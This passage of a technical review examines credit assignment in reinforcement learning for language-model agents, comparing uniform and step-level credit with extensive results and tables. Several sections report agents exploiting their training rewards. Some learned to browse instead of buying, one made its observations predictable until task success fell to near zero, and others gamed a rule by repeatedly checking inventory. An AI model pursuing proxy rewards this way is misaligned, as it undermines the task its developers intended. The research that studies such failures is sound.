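Telling a model to ignore information can backfire. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared models' decisions about people with the decisions the same models made when the text didn't mention race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average difference in log-odds was 3.85 with no instruction, 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, but they moved individual decisions further from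 those the model made without the information.

Giving the model an answer from a copy of itself that had never seen the information worked better. Both models in the study usually adopted the copy's answer, which brought their decisions closer to those made without the information. In disputes between a user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't.

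Christian and Mazor tested race, gender and flattery of the user, but not knowledge of an outcome, and the two models they used are now old. For credit assignment, the method would mean judging each step twice, first from the record up to that point and then from the full record and the result. A developer who wants a blind verdict can use the first judgment alone. The second is worth the extra computation only if the judge is allowed to revise its verdict in light of later events, in which case each revision would show how much the later information had changed the verdict.

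## Does more accurate credit train better agents?

Removing a judge's bias is worthwhile only if more accurate credit produces better agents, and there are strong arguments that it often doesn't. For example, under uniform credit, the shopping agent's wrong click averages −0.1 and the right click +0.5. The difference of 0.6 equals the true difference in their chances of success, and its standard error is only about 0.05 after 100 attempts with each click.

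*Back to the Definition* (2026) splits the error of uniform credit into noise, which shrinks with more attempts, and bias, which doesn't. As before, the bias is the same for both clicks, so it cancels out. A sceptic can therefore argue that finer credit mainly reduces noise, that more attempts also reduce it, and that mistakes in the finer credit may favour the wrong actions.

### The case for outcomes alone

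Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, a project that plans to release its code through Alibaba Research, argue that outcome-only training often fails because developers make too few attempts at each task. If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a hard task with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. If a group of 8 contains a single success, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt a credit of 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the update depends heavily on one lucky attempt.

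Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 AppWorld tasks, with 32 attempts per task, and rewarded an attempt only if it passed every test. Its success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. With more turns allowed at test time, the agent reached the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. Similar training raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

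Three methods that trained the same 32-billion-parameter model have published results on AppWorld. LOOP, a 2025 method that uses only the final outcome, solved 72.6% of the tasks, as did GVPO, which uses signals from the agent's execution. SALT, which assigns credit to individual steps, solved 66.2%. Finer credit gave no obvious advantage in these results, although the training set-ups differed.

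The next table shows how much AppWorld success fell when Pu and colleagues changed one part of their own method.

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch of attempts instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks left out | −6.0 |
| Long episodes count less per token | −5.4 |
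| Partial reward for passing some tests | −1.8 |

The partial reward still comes at the end and gives every step the same credit. These experiments show how well agents can learn with uniform credit, but they don't test whether crediting steps individually would have helped further. Each variant was run only once, and the agent trained with 8 attempts per task had a quarter as much experience to learn from.

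*AEL* (2026), which adapts the software around an agent, compares kinds of credit more directly. In a noisy domain, uniform credit scored 1.96, a language model's credit 1.87 and counterfactual credit 1.51. After the researchers fixed bugs in the credit code, both finer methods scored below zero, while a configuration with uniform credit scored 2.13. The bugs had apparently raised the finer methods' scores, so the original comparison is weak evidence about the effect of more accurate credit.

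### Long episodes and the echo trap

The sceptic's argument looks weaker in long episodes. In a fifty-step episode, a typical step changes the probability of success by at most about 0.07. When success is about as likely as failure, reliably detecting a difference of that size between two actions takes about 800 attempts with each. Training can pool similar situations, but a group of 32 attempts still provides little information about one such choice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, says step credit has become a central problem because this noise grows with episode length.

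There is limited direct evidence that more accurate credit helps more on longer tasks. RUDDER's advantage grew with the delay in one toy task, SPA-RL gained most on tasks of 25 to 29 steps, and FAULT did worse than GRPO on episodes of at most four steps. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on ALFWorld, which allows 50 steps, than on WebShop, which allows 15. Its method asks a pretrained model whether each step made progress and adds the standardized answers to the GRPO credit. Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. But the two benchmarks differ in much more than length, and the researchers used different settings for each.

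*RAGEN* (2025) describes a training failure, the "echo trap", that some researchers attribute to uniform credit. Agents trained on multi-turn tasks improved at first, then repeated the same memorized reasoning until their performance collapsed. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, says this happens because a lucky success earns the same reward as one reached through good reasoning, so training reinforces both.

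Uniform credit is probably not the only cause of collapse. PPO's critic gives different steps different credit, but PPO still collapsed in two of *RAGEN*'s environments, though later than GRPO. In a third environment, GRPO was more stable. Pu and colleagues also saw the variety of their agent's behaviour collapse. They prevented this without changing the credit, by penalizing the agent for moving away from the original model, which also raised success on development tasks from 81.6% to 87.3%.

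### What adding up protects

Suppose one shopping policy buys promptly, while another keeps browsing and succeeds less often. A judge gives +0.1 to every step that looks sensible, and all the steps in both policies look sensible.

| Policy | Steps | Chance of success | Judge's bonuses | Outcome plus bonuses | Conserved total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys promptly | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
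| Keeps browsing | 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Adding the judge's bonuses makes browsing a better policy than buying promptly. Subtracting their total from the last reward keeps the return unchanged, so the bonuses only move reward to earlier steps. RUDDER's theorem guarantees that buying promptly then remains the best policy.

Small added scores can be harmless. With a bonus below 1/30 per step, the prompt policy would still have the higher total. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition that the total score an agent can collect from the best action onwards must be higher than the total from any action that is worse for the outcome.

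Fan and colleagues encountered this problem on WebShop. Their untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high, and training taught it to browse more and buy less. They fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that naive rewards for every turn lowered performance by 14 points. But *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds judge scores directly to the outcome and reports that they help on long tasks.

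*Credit Where It Matters* (2026) and *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) redistribute GRPO's credit rather than the reward. They spread each episode's credit unevenly over its steps while preserving the credit's average or overall scale. RUDDER's theorem doesn't apply to these methods because training uses each step's credit separately instead of summing it over the episode.

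In the earlier saliency example, doubling the wrong click's weight in successful episodes was enough to make training encourage it. Cutting the other three steps' weights to two-thirds would conserve each episode's total credit, but training would still encourage the click. Conserving credit limits the size of the update but doesn't ensure that the update points in the right direction.

### Normalization can undo the protection

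Suppose every attempt fails after two steps, and a redistribution gives those steps rewards of +0.02 and −0.02. The rewards add up to the correct return of 0. If training standardizes the individual step rewards across the group, they become +1 and −1. Rewards of +0.002 and −0.002 would also become +1 and −1, so a tiny reward has as much influence as a real success in a group where half the attempts succeed.

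*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that small per-step rewards can make an agent much worse at its task. The agent predicted its next observation at every step and received a reward based on the change in its accuracy. These rewards totaled at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task. On ALFWorld, the agent learned to make its observations perfectly predictable, and its success rate fell to 0% or 1%, even when Wang cut the rewards to a tenth of their original size.

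Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the extra reward. This shows that the division caused the collapse, even though the usual guarantee for reward shaping didn't strictly apply because the extra reward depended on the agent's own predictions.

Normalization changes the objective even without step rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives tasks different weights. In large groups, a task with a 5% success rate gets about 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. These weights can change which policy training favours when improving on one task makes the agent worse at another. But *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that the division has repeatedly made training more stable and efficient.

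Fan and colleagues standardize the outcome and the step scores separately, and never divide the step scores by less than 0.1. This limits how much standardization can magnify tiny differences between step scores, but the step scores can still change which policy is best.

### Is accuracy the cause of the gain?

A method with finer credit may also use more computation, make larger updates or bring in knowledge from another model. To find out whether more accurate credit is what improves the agent, researchers have to hold these other factors fixed and change only the credit.

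*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its method, PROVER, uses a language model to compare successful and failed attempts and pick up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. PROVER then runs eight continuations from just before those turns and eight from just after them. If the success rate is higher after the turns than before, PROVER adds the increase to their GRPO credit.

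| Method | Average success, 2-billion-parameter model | Average success, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with a matched number of extra attempts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| CriticSearch, using the judge's labels directly | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The averages cover ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions. Extra attempts alone didn't help, which is evidence against the sceptics. But with the larger model, PROVER generated only 2% to 17% more tokens per update than GRPO, so this comparison doesn't test the much larger groups that Pu and colleagues recommend.

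Jung and colleagues also tested a version of PROVER that picked turns at random and measured their effects in the same way. The larger model then averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO, so accurate measurement wasn't enough unless the measured turns mattered. PROVER's credit also isn't strictly accurate, because the method discards negative estimates. When success and failure are about equally likely, turns with no effect receive an average bonus of about 0.1 by chance.

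*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for individual steps, and gives the step credit more weight when the agent's response was more surprising. This reached 96.9% success on ALFWorld, compared with 93.1% for the best constant weight. Shuffling the surprise scores within each episode, which keeps the same scores but assigns them to the wrong steps, lowered success to 88.5%. Weighting the wrong steps was therefore worse than weighting all steps equally, although each setting had only one trained model.

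Other shuffling tests are harder to interpret:

| Source | What the researchers shuffled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CausalEvo* (2026) | Credits used to choose an agent's instructions | 17 of 24 answers correct with the right credits, 15 with shuffled ones |
| *How Much, Then Where* (2026) | Environment replies used to divide credit among tokens | The top token's share of credit fell from 31% to 14%; the test doesn't measure success |
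| *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) | Token credits in mathematical reasoning | Shuffled credit did worse than correctly placed credit, but better than credit from prompts altered to change the answer |

Wang's experiments show why such controls are needed. The agent's success rate was 68.6% when it learned to predict observations in a separate training exercise without a reward. The rate averaged 78.8% when the exercise used shuffled or random text instead. The extra exercise seems to have helped for some reason other than its content.

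Bad credit can also be much worse than none. Fan and colleagues replaced their decision model with a rule that approved any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step. After 60 updates, success on ALFWorld was 37.1% with GRPO, 11.4% with the rule and 72.1% with the decision model. Agents trained with the rule spent more time looking around and checking their inventory, both of which the rule approved. This comparison shows that the content of the scores matters, but better guidance may explain some of the gain, because the decision model also brought in outside knowledge and had instructions to favour searching new places.

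Researchers have also corrupted outcome labels in reasoning tasks. Randomly reversing 30% of success and failure labels reduces the expected difference in reward between a success and a failure from 1 to 0.4, which weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that models can still improve under this kind of noise, but less efficiently. Results differ on how much harm wrong labels do. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses with 20% to 30% of labels wrong, while *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found results close to those with clean labels in most settings with up to 30% wrong.

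None of these experiments gradually varies the accuracy of step credit while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could do this by measuring each step's effect with continuations, swapping a growing share of those values between steps, and training several agents at each share. If accuracy causes the gain, success should fall as the share of swapped values rises.

Current reporting makes it hard to settle the question by comparing papers. Zhang checked the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models:

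| What the paper reports | Papers, of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison using matched episodes | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for all methods | 19 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most of the 42 papers Zhang reviews test whether results get worse without the credit method, but fewer than half fully match the conditions of the runs they compare, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. The papers aren't a random sample, and missing information doesn't show that a method fails. Zhang also finds no systematic answer to whether a fixed budget is better spent on more attempts or on finer credit, but conjectures that finer credit becomes the better choice as episodes get longer.

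### Training an agent and explaining an episode

Credit that works well for training can be a poor explanation of a single episode. Training averages uniform credit over successes and failures, but a developer looking at one success sees only that the wrong click received +0.6 credit and may conclude that the click helped.

PROVER's measurements have the same limitation. With eight continuations on each side of a segment, the standard error of the segment's effect can be as high as 0.25. Training can use thousands of such estimates, but a single one can't reliably show that a decision mattered unless the effect was very large. Running hundreds of continuations for every step would be impractical in training, but might be worthwhile for investigating a serious failure.

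Systematic errors, such as a judge's tendency to blame late steps, harm both training and diagnosis. Diagnosis is also difficult because there may be no single faulty step to find. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents can fail because they omit an action, gather too little evidence or explore unproductively. If the shopping agent never checks a product's size, the most useful explanation is the missing check, which can't be identified by dividing credit among the recorded steps.
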